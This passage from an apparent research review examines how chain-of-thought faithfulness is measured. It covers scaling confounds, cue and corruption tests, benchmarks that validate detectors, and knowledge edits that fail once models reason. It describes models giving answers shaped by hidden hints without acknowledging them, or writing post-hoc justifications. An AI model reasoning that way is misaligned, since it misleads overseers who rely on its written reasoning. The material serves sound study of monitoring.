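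*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It found a similar pattern in some families, but at different sizes. The small Pythia models began to look less faithful with size at 1 billion parameters, while the Llama 2 models already looked less faithful with size from 7 billion upwards.

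They also noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it looks completely unfaithful. To correct for this, they divided by a measure of the model's preference for particular letters:

normalised score = share of answers that match with and without a chain / share of letters that match after shuffling the options

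The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, divided by the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the options are shuffled, both times without a chain. A higher score means less faithful reasoning. For a model that always picks A, both shares are 1, so the score is 1. A model that knows every answer also gives the same answer with and without a chain. But if there are four options, shuffling leaves the correct one at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its score is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

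After this correction, the weakest models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the score, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the score measures faithfulness. They are right to doubt this, but the 74% overstates the evidence because the correction itself creates part of the link between accuracy and the score. A model that knows nothing scores about 1 however strongly it prefers certain letters, and a model that knows everything scores 4. Better evidence against the original score is that accuracy limits how many answers can change.

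### Tasks that need the written steps

The trend reverses when a model can't do the task without writing out its steps. Xin (*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, 2026) had open models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one arrangement with another possible one and checked whether the model continued correctly from the replacement. With four or more swaps, models that could do the task by writing out the steps did no better than chance (1 in 24) without them.

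In the Qwen3 family, the share of runs that followed the altered arrangement rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. Across all 25 models tested, this share correlated at 0.99 with the models' accuracy in tracking the letters in unaltered runs. Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps when a task requires them.

The data show that larger models are clearly better at carrying out the steps, but not that they depend on them more. Xin counts a model as following the altered arrangement only if it also gets every later swap right, and small models often don't. The smallest Qwen3 base model reached some other wrong arrangement in 77% of runs and returned to the true one in only 4%. Xin tries to control for ability by keeping only problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the altered point, and the trend with size remains. But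 this control doesn't cover the later swaps.

No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of runs, so models of this size seem unable to reach the answer except through their written steps. This may change with more capable models. On problems with only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

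*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) appears to contradict both patterns. The researchers inserted a flawed argument at the start of the chain of thought in 12 open reasoning models. To pass, a model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent or explain any change of position, and the flawed argument had to change the position of its reasoning or its answer. A model could therefore pass by following the argument to a wrong answer, and fail by returning to the right answer without explaining the switch. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and passing was only 0.09.

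But a stronger model or an easier task affects the scores mainly through those average differences, so the low correlation doesn't show that models of different ability can be compared fairly. The definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the flaw and keeps its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. Such a model is reading its reasoning carefully, so some models' scores will fall as they get better at catching errors.

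### When an edit makes a model less able

An edit can change a model's score just by damaging the model. The imagined model can answer 80 of 100 questions without a chain of thought. Suppose an edit reduces that number to 60, but the model can still answer the other 20 by writing out its reasoning. Destroying its chains can now change up to 40 answers instead of 20. The corruption score may double, and a researcher who looks only at the score would report that the edit made the reasoning more faithful.

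On a task that needs the written steps, damaging the model can instead lower its faithfulness score. Xin compressed the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4-bit precision, which saves memory but makes the stored numbers less exact. The share of runs with correct steps up to the point of alteration fell from 96.2% to 88.3%. The faithfulness score, which is the share that followed an altered step, fell from 91.3% to 86.9%, even though compression isn't aimed at the model's reasoning.

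Cue tests have a related problem, because a less able model may follow a cue more often. In an invented example, researchers give a model 100 questions that each contain a cue, both before and after editing the model.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers moved by the cue | 20 | 40 |
| Chains that acknowledge the cue | 5 | 12 |
| Chains that don't mention it | 15 | 28 |
| Acknowledgement rate | 25% | 30% |
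| Hidden cue use | 75% | 70% |

Both rates improve because they are shares of only the answers that the cue changed. But someone who reads the chains of thought would now miss the cue's influence on 28 questions instead of 15. Along with the acknowledgement rate, Young reports how often hints change the answer and how accurate the model is without hints. Here, the first of these two figures would show that the cue had become twice as effective.

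### What a before-and-after comparison has to report

The totals in the example don't show what happened on any particular question. The original 20 answers may still follow the cue, with the same five chains acknowledging it. The other seven acknowledgements would then come from the 20 newly moved answers, a rate of 35%. Or the edit may have removed all five original acknowledgements, so that all 12 come from new cases. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers must ask the same questions in both conditions and match the results question by question.

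With matched questions, they can report gains and losses separately. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this when they compare models with and without activation steering:

change in acknowledgement = (chains that gain an acknowledgement − chains that lose one) / all matched chains

Suppose 60 of 100 chains don't mention the cue at first. If steering adds a mention to 15 of those and removes it from 15 of the other 40, the number of chains that mention it stays the same. A researcher who counted only the chains that started without a mention would report that steering fixed 25% of them. Nguyen and colleagues found several cases where large gains came with similarly large losses. Gains and losses in accuracy also need to be counted together, as the LogiQA result shows.

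The denominator has to be explicit because it determines what the score measures. Nguyen and colleagues include every matched chain, even if the cue didn't affect the answer, so their score could rise just because the model mentions irrelevant cues more often. They therefore also report how often the model chooses the cued answer and how often it does so without mentioning the cue. Filtering can change the denominator too. Han and colleagues score a model only on questions where the flawed argument opposes its initial position. This kept 92% of the questions for Qwen3-8B and 78% for Qwen3-32B, so the models' respective scores of 42% and 73% come from partly different questions.

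Comparing accuracy with and without a chain of thought shows whether the edit changed how many questions the model needs to reason about. If accuracy without a chain falls and the corruption score rises, the score may have risen only because the model lost ability. Researchers can check this by comparing scores on only the questions that the model answers correctly without a chain both before and after the edit. This comparison leaves out the questions that the edit affected most, so they should report the full results as well.

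Degenerate output, which loops or stops making sense, can raise or lower a score. Llama-3.2-3B followed Xin's altered arrangement in 29% of runs, but 54% of its runs contained no readable answer. Among runs with a readable answer, it followed the alteration about 63% of the time. A test that treats any change of answer as evidence of faithfulness might count an unreadable reply as a change, as probably happened with o4-mini in Basu and Chakraborty's comparison. In a cue test, a model that loops never chooses the cued answer, so the case is left out of the rate. The number of degenerate outputs in each condition should therefore appear next to the score.

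Finally, the comparison needs a control edit of equal size that is unrelated to the behaviour under study. For a knowledge edit in the weights, this could be a change of the same magnitude in the same layers to an unrelated fact. For activation steering, it could be a random vector of the same length. In experiments by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, unlearning an irrelevant sentence served as the control, and it accounted for a large share of the changed answers. Edits of equal size can still damage the model to different degrees, so the control needs its own accuracy figures. If an unrelated edit in the invented example also doubled the number of moved answers and raised acknowledgement to 30%, the content of the original edit would explain neither change.

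## Can the tests tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning?

Faithfulness tests often give different results for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared eight existing tests on 11 open models. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, never passed the early answering, filler tokens or adding mistakes tests, and always passed the paraphrasing test and a cue test. Its answers didn't respond to any of the changes, which counts as failing the first three tests and passing the other two.

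These results don't show which test is right. To find out, researchers need examples of reasoning already known to be faithful or unfaithful. To get such examples, they have edited models so that the reason for an answer is known in advance, designed tasks whose answers reveal how the model reached them, and asked people to judge the written reasoning.

### Two copies of a model with different reasons

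Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use knowledge edits to build a benchmark called Causal Diagnosticity. For the example question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two edited copies of a model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The explanation that she is a lawyer is just as fluent, supports the same answer and is also false in the real world, so a test can't use any of these qualities to tell which explanation is faithful.

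The researchers give both explanations to the same copy and run a faithfulness test on each. The test's diagnosticity is how often it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and *d* is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if the unfaithful one scores higher. A test that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

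The rule for ties strongly affects the diagnosticity of tests with a yes/no result. Suppose such a test gives both explanations the same result in six pairs out of ten, scores the faithful one higher in three, and scores the unfaithful one higher in one. Its diagnosticity is (3 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6. A stricter formula that counted ties as failures would give 0.3, which looks worse than guessing, even though the test scores the faithful explanation higher three times as often as the unfaithful one. Under that formula, a test that always tied would get zero, even though it never scored an unfaithful explanation higher.

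Zaman and Srivastava make most of their edits by putting a new fact in the prompt, where it stays unchanged throughout the test. They also try MEMIT, which writes new facts into the model's weights.

### The tasks and the tests

The benchmark has four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna. In the analogy task, the model completes sentences such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with either Tonga or France. One copy of the model can choose France because Athens and Paris are both capitals. In the other copy, an edit has given France a different capital, which leaves only the weaker relation that Athens and Paris are cities in those countries. Since that relation holds in both copies, the researchers have to run the tests on the copy with the changed capital, where the explanation about capitals is clearly unfaithful.

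In object counting, a model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two. It is still two for a copy of the model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, but the fruits are now the countertop and the kiwifruit. The multi-hop task uses 200 StrategyQA questions that require several facts. GPT-4o changed one fact in two different ways without changing the answer, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

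The main experiments use synthetic explanations that the researchers built to fit the edits, because an edited model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact.

Zaman and Srivastava evaluate six tests, including the four corruption tests of Lanham and colleagues, which they score by how much corrupting the explanation lowers the answer's probability. They keep the sign of this change, so an explanation gets a lower score if corrupting it raises that probability. Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign in their True-Thinking Score, and Zaman and Srivastava report that this choice has a large effect on the results.

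A fifth test, simulatability, checks whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the larger model's answer. The sixth, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, estimates how much each token (a word or word piece) in the prompt contributes to the answer by hiding different sets of tokens and measuring how the answer's probability changes. It then does the same for each token of the explanation and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which is 1 if they are proportional and can fall to −1. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is about 0.46.

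The benchmark can only assess tests that accept a ready-made explanation, so it leaves out Counterfactual Edits, in which researchers insert words into the prompt and check whether the model's new explanation mentions them. It can't assess ordinary cue tests for the same reason.

### Which tests did better than chance?

The table gives the diagnosticity of the tests for chains of thought, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

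| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
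| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

Filler tokens was the only test to score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. On the multi-hop questions, no other test in the table scored significantly above 0.5 with either model. CC-SHAP was nearly perfect on analogies with Gemma but well below chance on the same analogies with Qwen.

Simulatability, which the researchers applied to explanations given after the answer, scored between 0.499 and 0.512 throughout, a result the benchmark's design more or less guarantees. A small model that reads "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" can predict the answer "no" as easily as one that reads that she is a researcher, so the two explanations in nearly every pair get the same score.

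The filler tokens test also succeeds for a fairly simple reason, which is that it favors explanations that leave the model more confident in its answer. The score is the model's confidence in its answer after reading the explanation, minus its confidence after reading dots. Zaman and Srivastava tried a variant that replaces every explanation with the same short filler. The confidence subtracted is then the same for both explanations in a pair, so the one that leaves the model more confident always scores higher. This variant did better than the original on three tasks and about equally well on object counting.

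The test therefore probably detects a clash between the explanation and the prompt. A copy that has just been told that Rihanna is a researcher is less sure of its answer after reading that she is a lawyer. Early answering may work similarly. It keeps only the first third of the explanation, which for either sentence about Rihanna is "Rihanna is a". Detecting such a clash is useful, but a compatible explanation can make a model more confident even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

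The yes/no versions of the corruption tests did much worse than the continuous ones. With Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.500 on fact-checking in its yes/no version and 0.828 in its continuous version, and all the yes/no scores lay between 0.444 and 0.571. The new fact stays in the prompt, so the model can usually give the same answer however badly the researchers damage the explanation, and most pairs presumably tie.

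The ranking of the tests may not carry over to larger models. In versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions, the diagnosticity of filler tokens on analogies fell from 0.934 with 7 billion parameters to 0.358 with 32 billion and 0.218 with 72 billion. On object counting, it rose from 0.663 with the smallest of these models to 0.903 with the largest. Either filler tokens, the best test on the benchmark, gives the higher score to the unfaithful explanation in most of the largest model's analogies, or the benchmark has mislabelled those explanations.

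### Did the edits take hold?

The labels are right only if the edits worked. If the model still treats Paris as the capital of France, the explanation about capitals may be the faithful one. Zaman and Srivastava check this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. An edited copy should assign lower perplexity to its own explanation than to the other copy's. With prompt edits, this held for nearly all pairs in fact-checking and a smaller share in multi-hop reasoning and object counting. In the analogy task it held for fewer than half, probably because the edits contradict very well-known facts.

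This is a fairly weak check in both directions. Stating in the prompt that Rihanna is a researcher lowers the perplexity of a sentence that repeats this, even if the model ignores the fact when it answers. In the analogy task, the two explanations also use different wording, and a sentence about Paris being the capital of France might have low perplexity just because it is common. Still, the analogy scores, including the extreme ones for CC-SHAP and for filler tokens in the 72-billion-parameter model, are poor evidence about any of the tests.

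Changing how the cases are built strongly affects the leading test's results. The table shows the diagnosticity of filler tokens with Qwen2.5-7B. MEMIT needs facts in a fixed format that doesn't suit the multi-hop questions.

| Edit and explanation | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit, synthetic explanation | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
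| MEMIT edit, synthetic explanation | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | n/a |
| Prompt edit, model's own explanation | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

By the perplexity check, MEMIT's edits took hold much less often than prompt edits in fact-checking, which could explain why the score there fell to chance. But the score also fell to chance in object counting, where MEMIT's edits took hold more often. None of the four corruption tests scored above 0.507 with MEMIT in that task. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method has no substantial effect on the overall results, because the differences outside fact-checking were not statistically significant, but the scores for filler tokens make that hard to accept.

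The last row matters most in practice because people want to test explanations that models write themselves. On these, filler tokens did no better than guessing, partly because the models' explanations in the analogy and object-counting tasks often didn't reflect the edit, so neither explanation in a pair was clearly more faithful. That doesn't explain the score of 0.485 in fact-checking, where the edits nearly always succeeded. Paraphrasing, one of the weaker tests on synthetic explanations, did best on the models' own, scoring 0.596 in fact-checking and 0.670 on the multi-hop questions.

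The finding that the filler tokens test performs best holds for short synthetic explanations and facts stated in the prompt. It gives little reason to trust the test on a long chain of thought from an unedited model.

### Answers that reveal the computation

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, design tasks in which the output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place. They label each chain of thought automatically by comparing it with those computations, without editing the model. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks.

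The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. As with diagnosticity, 0.5 is chance, but here the two chains usually answer different questions. Most tests scored close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best test for whole chains reached 0.70, and the best for single steps, a different test, reached 0.59. Both required a lot of computation, and neither worked well across settings.

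*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a part of BonaFide that consists of questions with a misleading hint. As in a cue test, the benchmark keeps only chains whose answer follows the hint, and labels them unfaithful if they omit the hint or invent another source for the answer. It labels 889 of the 1,016 chains in this part unfaithful.

Because of these labels, the benchmark compares two kinds of test. The mediation analysis in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that a chain can carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. A corruption test would correctly detect that such a chain affects the answer, but BonaFide would count this as an error. Poor agreement with these labels therefore shows that corruption tests can't replace cue tests, not that they fail to measure whether a model uses its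 reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly argues that what such benchmarks call ground truth remains tied to particular tasks and ways of building the cases.

### Labels from human readers

The other source of labels is human judgement. For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues had two experts label each chain separately, recording whether it was faithful, how confident they were and, for unfaithful chains, which steps made them unfaithful. The experts then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle.

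Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. These figures are less impressive than they would be for independent judgements, because they were calculated after discussion and the removal of unresolved cases.

The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. Post-hoc reasoning accounted for 42% of the unfaithful chains. Spurious reasoning, whose steps don't really connect with the question or the answer, accounted for 58%. Shen and colleagues divide these into eight more specific signs. The most common were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

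All of these are features of the text. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that people can't label faithfulness at all, because nobody understands how billions of parameters interact to produce an answer. The triangle problem supports their argument, since the same derivation could be faithful or unfaithful. The labels in FaithCoT-Bench are probably best understood as experts' suspicions about what the model did, which are worth predicting but could be wrong.

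Shen and colleagues used these labels to compare 11 detectors of unfaithful chains. Their main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful chains and seldom flags faithful ones. The table gives some of the detectors' F1 scores, averaged over the four subjects. The LLM judge in the last row assesses the chain as a whole.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
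|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Adding mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Early answering | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Paraphrasing | 45 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| LLM judge | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

The judge scored highest on average, but on Gemini's biology answers it scored 42.5, below early answering (63.2) and removing steps (66.7). Its overall advantage may also arise because it reads the same text as the experts and looks for the same sort of signs, so the two could agree without either having access to what the model did.

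Much of the drop in F1 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini arose because they wrote fewer unfaithful chains, which lowers the F1 of random guessing too. The judge beat guessing by 34 points for Llama, 31 for Qwen, 32 for GPT-4o-mini and 24 for Gemini, so only Gemini's chains look noticeably harder to judge. Shen and colleagues instead infer from the lower scores that more capable models write more deceptively plausible reasoning.

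Angdembay and colleagues also measured AUROC on the released data. The step-removal test scored 0.349 on the two open models' chains, so it would have scored higher with its classifications reversed. A detector that flagged every wrong answer and nothing else would have scored 0.696. The only method they tried that beat this was an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.782 on the full set of labelled chains.

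They then analysed right and wrong answers separately, so that a detector could not score well just by spotting mistakes. The judge scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. On wrong answers, none of the other methods was detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. This is a serious weakness, because 69% of the chains that the experts called unfaithful led to wrong answers.

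The step-removal test again gave a reversed result on a set of chains with no human labels. Angdembay and colleagues gave the two open models a hint towards the right answer on maths problems the models had just got wrong, and kept the chains that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with chains from problems the models had solved unaided. The test scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They acknowledge that this is partly due to how they chose the problems, since the models needed the written steps less on problems they had solved unaided.

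They also used probes to test whether artificially produced unfaithful chains resemble those the experts had flagged. They produced some of the artificial chains by telling a model to justify a given answer. Probes recognised these chains in all seven models they tried, but the same probes failed on the chains that experts had labelled. Probes trained on the hinted maths chains carried over only modestly to Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616, and not to Qwen's. Unfaithful reasoning produced on demand may therefore be a poor model of the kind that arises naturally. Explanations built around a knowledge edit could have the same weakness.

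### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank think the usual tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. These tests alter a model's inputs and check whether its outputs fit together, without examining how the model produced them. A model might produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes whose results happen to agree, or use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. The two regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They say CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, although they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings than tests that compare only outputs.

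Their argument is strongest for explanations given after the answer, because these can't have caused it. It is slightly overstated for a chain of thought. If altering the chain changes the answer, the text was one of the answer's causes, even if it doesn't state the reasons accurately, so the test shows more than agreement between two outputs. The argument applies less to tests that change the weights, such as the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues. It does apply to the main results from Causal Diagnosticity, because editing a prompt only alters the input.

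Faithful reasoning also probably doesn't require every form of self-consistency. CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the words of the prompt in the same proportions as the answer does. But an answer of "no" might depend mostly on the word "singer", while a full explanation also has to repeat Rihanna's name and the new fact. The words' contributions to the answer and to the explanation could therefore differ considerably even if the explanation were accurate.

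Pres and colleagues, by contrast, propose training models to be self-consistent. They define a function that scores a group of related prompts and responses 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would then raise the average score. For a chain of thought, they would alter whatever factor it gives as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If the chain of thought attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debt, the model's decision should change when the debt is much smaller.

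This has practical value even if Parcalabescu and Frank are right, because reasoning that correctly predicts what a model would do in other cases helps anyone overseeing the model. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a function in unhelpful ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine the function with ordinary training for helpfulness.

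Like the unlearning test, though, this check starts from the reasons written in the chain. Varying the debt would not reveal that the applicant's religion also affected the answer. Someone would have to suspect this and vary the religion too.

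## What happens to the reasoning when a fact is edited?

Researchers who edit a fact to correct or update a model usually judge the edit by the model's answers. But the chain of thought before an answer may use the new fact, leave it out or contradict it.

### Writing a fact into a weight matrix

Every layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes the activations of one token at a time. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, describe it as two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

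output = *W* σ(*Ux*)

Here *x* is the incoming vector of activations. Researchers often treat this network as a store of facts, in which *k* = σ(*Ux*) is the lookup key and *Wk* is the value returned.

Suppose we want a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The editing method ROME finds the key *k* that the network computes for the Eiffel Tower and a value *v* that would lead the model to answer "Rome". It then replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where

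Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying Δ*W* by *k* gives *v* − *Wk*, so the new matrix returns exactly *v* for this key. The vector *u* determines how much the edit changes the values for other keys. If *u*ᵀ*k* is 10 for the Eiffel Tower's key and 1 for the Louvre's, the Louvre's value shifts a tenth as far. ROME chooses *u* to keep these side effects small on ordinary text.

MEMIT extends this to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds the constraint Δ*W K*₀ ≈ 0, where the columns of *K*₀ are the keys of facts that should stay the same. The edited matrix then returns nearly the same values for those keys as before. Researchers call all three locate-then-edit methods because they first identify where the model stores a fact and then change the weights there.

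*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the four usual scores for an edit. The table illustrates them with an edit about the Eiffel Tower.

| Score | Example question | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: does the model give the new fact? | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome |
| Generalisation: does it do so when the wording changes? | Where would a tourist go to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
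| Locality: do unrelated answers stay the same? | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris, as before |
| Portability: does the model use what follows from the new fact? | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |

### One question, four outcomes

To answer the river question, the model has to find the city and then the city's river. The edit changes only the first step. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can name either the old or the new city there, and then give either the old or the new river as its answer.

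| City in the reasoning | River in the answer | Score based on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | Tiber | success |
| Paris | Tiber | success |
| Rome | Seine | failure |
| Paris | Seine | failure |

A score based only on the answer misses the second outcome, in which the edit changes the answer but the written reasoning misleads the reader about why. For example, the model might write that the tower stands in Paris and then answer "the Tiber" without explanation, or it might invent a link by claiming that the Tiber runs through Paris.

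The score also doesn't distinguish between the two failures. In the third outcome, the model has the new fact but doesn't work out what follows from it, while in the fourth it reasons as if it had never been edited. The reasoning in the fourth may be faithful, because a model that still relies on Paris and writes "Paris" is reporting its reasoning accurately. The first outcome doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the model could have had the answer before it wrote the steps, as with the triangle problem.

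### Reasoning can undo an edit

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested the same edited models with and without a chain of thought. They edited Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, on two sets of facts. FictBio contains realistic updates, such as a company appointing a new, fictional chief executive. MQuAKE-CF contains counterfactual ones, such as Japan having Swedish as its official language. The table shows how often the model gave the new fact when asked for it directly.

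| Method | FictBio, no reasoning | FictBio, with reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, no reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 5.3% | 78.0% | 24.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 9.6% | 93.2% | 28.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 17.5% | 97.6% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.3% |

With the three locate-then-edit methods, most of the edits disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. The edits seem to have changed the model's immediate answers while leaving the old knowledge available to its reasoning. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because on FictBio the model edited with ROME answered 88.6% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly when it reasoned, compared with 76.3% when it didn't. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, but its edits survived, so not all weight edits have this problem.

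Ren and colleagues edited one fact at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, and restored the model after each edit. Averaged over 100 facts, reliability was only 36% for ROME and 43% for AlphaEdit. It was 80% and 83% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size that isn't trained for long reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, so Gao and colleagues' comparison within a single model is better evidence that the reasoning causes the low reliability.

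A retrieval baseline, which finds the new fact in a list and puts it in the prompt, reached 85% on the DeepSeek model. Its portability was 42%, compared with 18% for ROME and 9% for AlphaEdit. The model can therefore often reason from a new fact in its prompt, even though it usually fails to when the same fact is edited into its weights.

Ren and colleagues also print several failed cases. In one, the edit made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", then corrected this and concluded that Eteocles was a Frankish king whose father was Clovis I. This answer matches neither the old fact nor the new one, although the researchers present it as outdated knowledge overriding the edit. The edit seems to have led the model to treat Eteocles as a Frank and then produce a more plausible Frankish father.

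Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model wrote that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, then that it was the name of the star, and then answered "Hercules", the old and correct answer. A score based only on the answer would record a failure but miss that the model had invented support for a word the edit introduced. In a third case, the model lost track of a question about Kanye West's child and discussed a film role instead. The researchers don't report how common each kind of failure is.

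### Where the old fact survives

An edited model can also give the old answer without writing a chain of thought. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but the old answer when certain text precedes the question. The paper uses three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that mentions the old answer, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

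On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 100% on the plain questions. When the Wikipedia summary came before the question, the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55% for ROME and 53% for MEMIT. Xie and colleagues chose the test cases because they showed this kind of reversal, so the figures don't measure how often edits fail in general. But they show that an edited model can score perfectly on plain questions and still contain the old fact.

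To find where the old fact remained in the edited model, the researchers ran the model with and without the added text, then copied activations from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying later-layer activations at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one. The researchers traced this effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Locate-then-edit methods change the feed-forward networks, so these heads can still supply the old fact.

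This might help explain why reasoning undoes edits. If a model writes "Paris" while considering where the Eiffel Tower is, even just to question it, the word becomes part of the text the model reads next and could act like the added text in these experiments. None of these studies tested that link directly, but one could by deleting mentions of the old answer from the reasoning and letting the model continue.

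Yang and colleagues studied how GPT-J and Qwen3-8B answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. The middle entity (the city in our example) activates neurons that help retrieve the next fact. An edit can change the answer to "Which city?" without changing this later process. Writing out the steps didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where AlphaEdit's portability on FictBio was 4.3% without reasoning and 3.6% with it. Written steps should help if the model writes "Rome", because it can then read the city and recall the Tiber, but they can't help if the first step states the old fact.

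### Damage to reasoning in general

Editing can also harm reasoning unrelated to the edited fact. Ren and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model on five maths benchmarks, where its average accuracy was 53.5% before any edits. After ten successive edits with ROME it was 50.7%, and after 100 it was zero. With AlphaEdit it was 53.9% after ten edits and 53.1% after 100. On difficult science questions from GPQA, ten ROME edits reduced accuracy from 28.8% to 18.7%.

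AlphaEdit therefore preserved the model's ability to reason, but the reasoning often did not use the new fact. AlphaEdit's stability also depends on the model. In the same study, it scored almost zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct after a long series of edits.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the damage. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For each direction, they calculate

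relative change = size of the shift caused by the edit / usual size of the activations in that direction

A shift of 0.05 is negligible where activations usually have a size of 10, because the ratio is only 0.005. Where the usual size is 0.01, the ratio is 5, so the edit overwhelms the original signal. Such changes could add up over successive edits.

This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the difference between ROME and AlphaEdit. After a single edit to the DeepSeek model, both methods produced ratios above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in six of the seven layers that the researchers list. Such ratios are evidently compatible with normal reasoning, because ten edits with either method left maths accuracy almost unchanged. Only ROME's edits later destroyed it.

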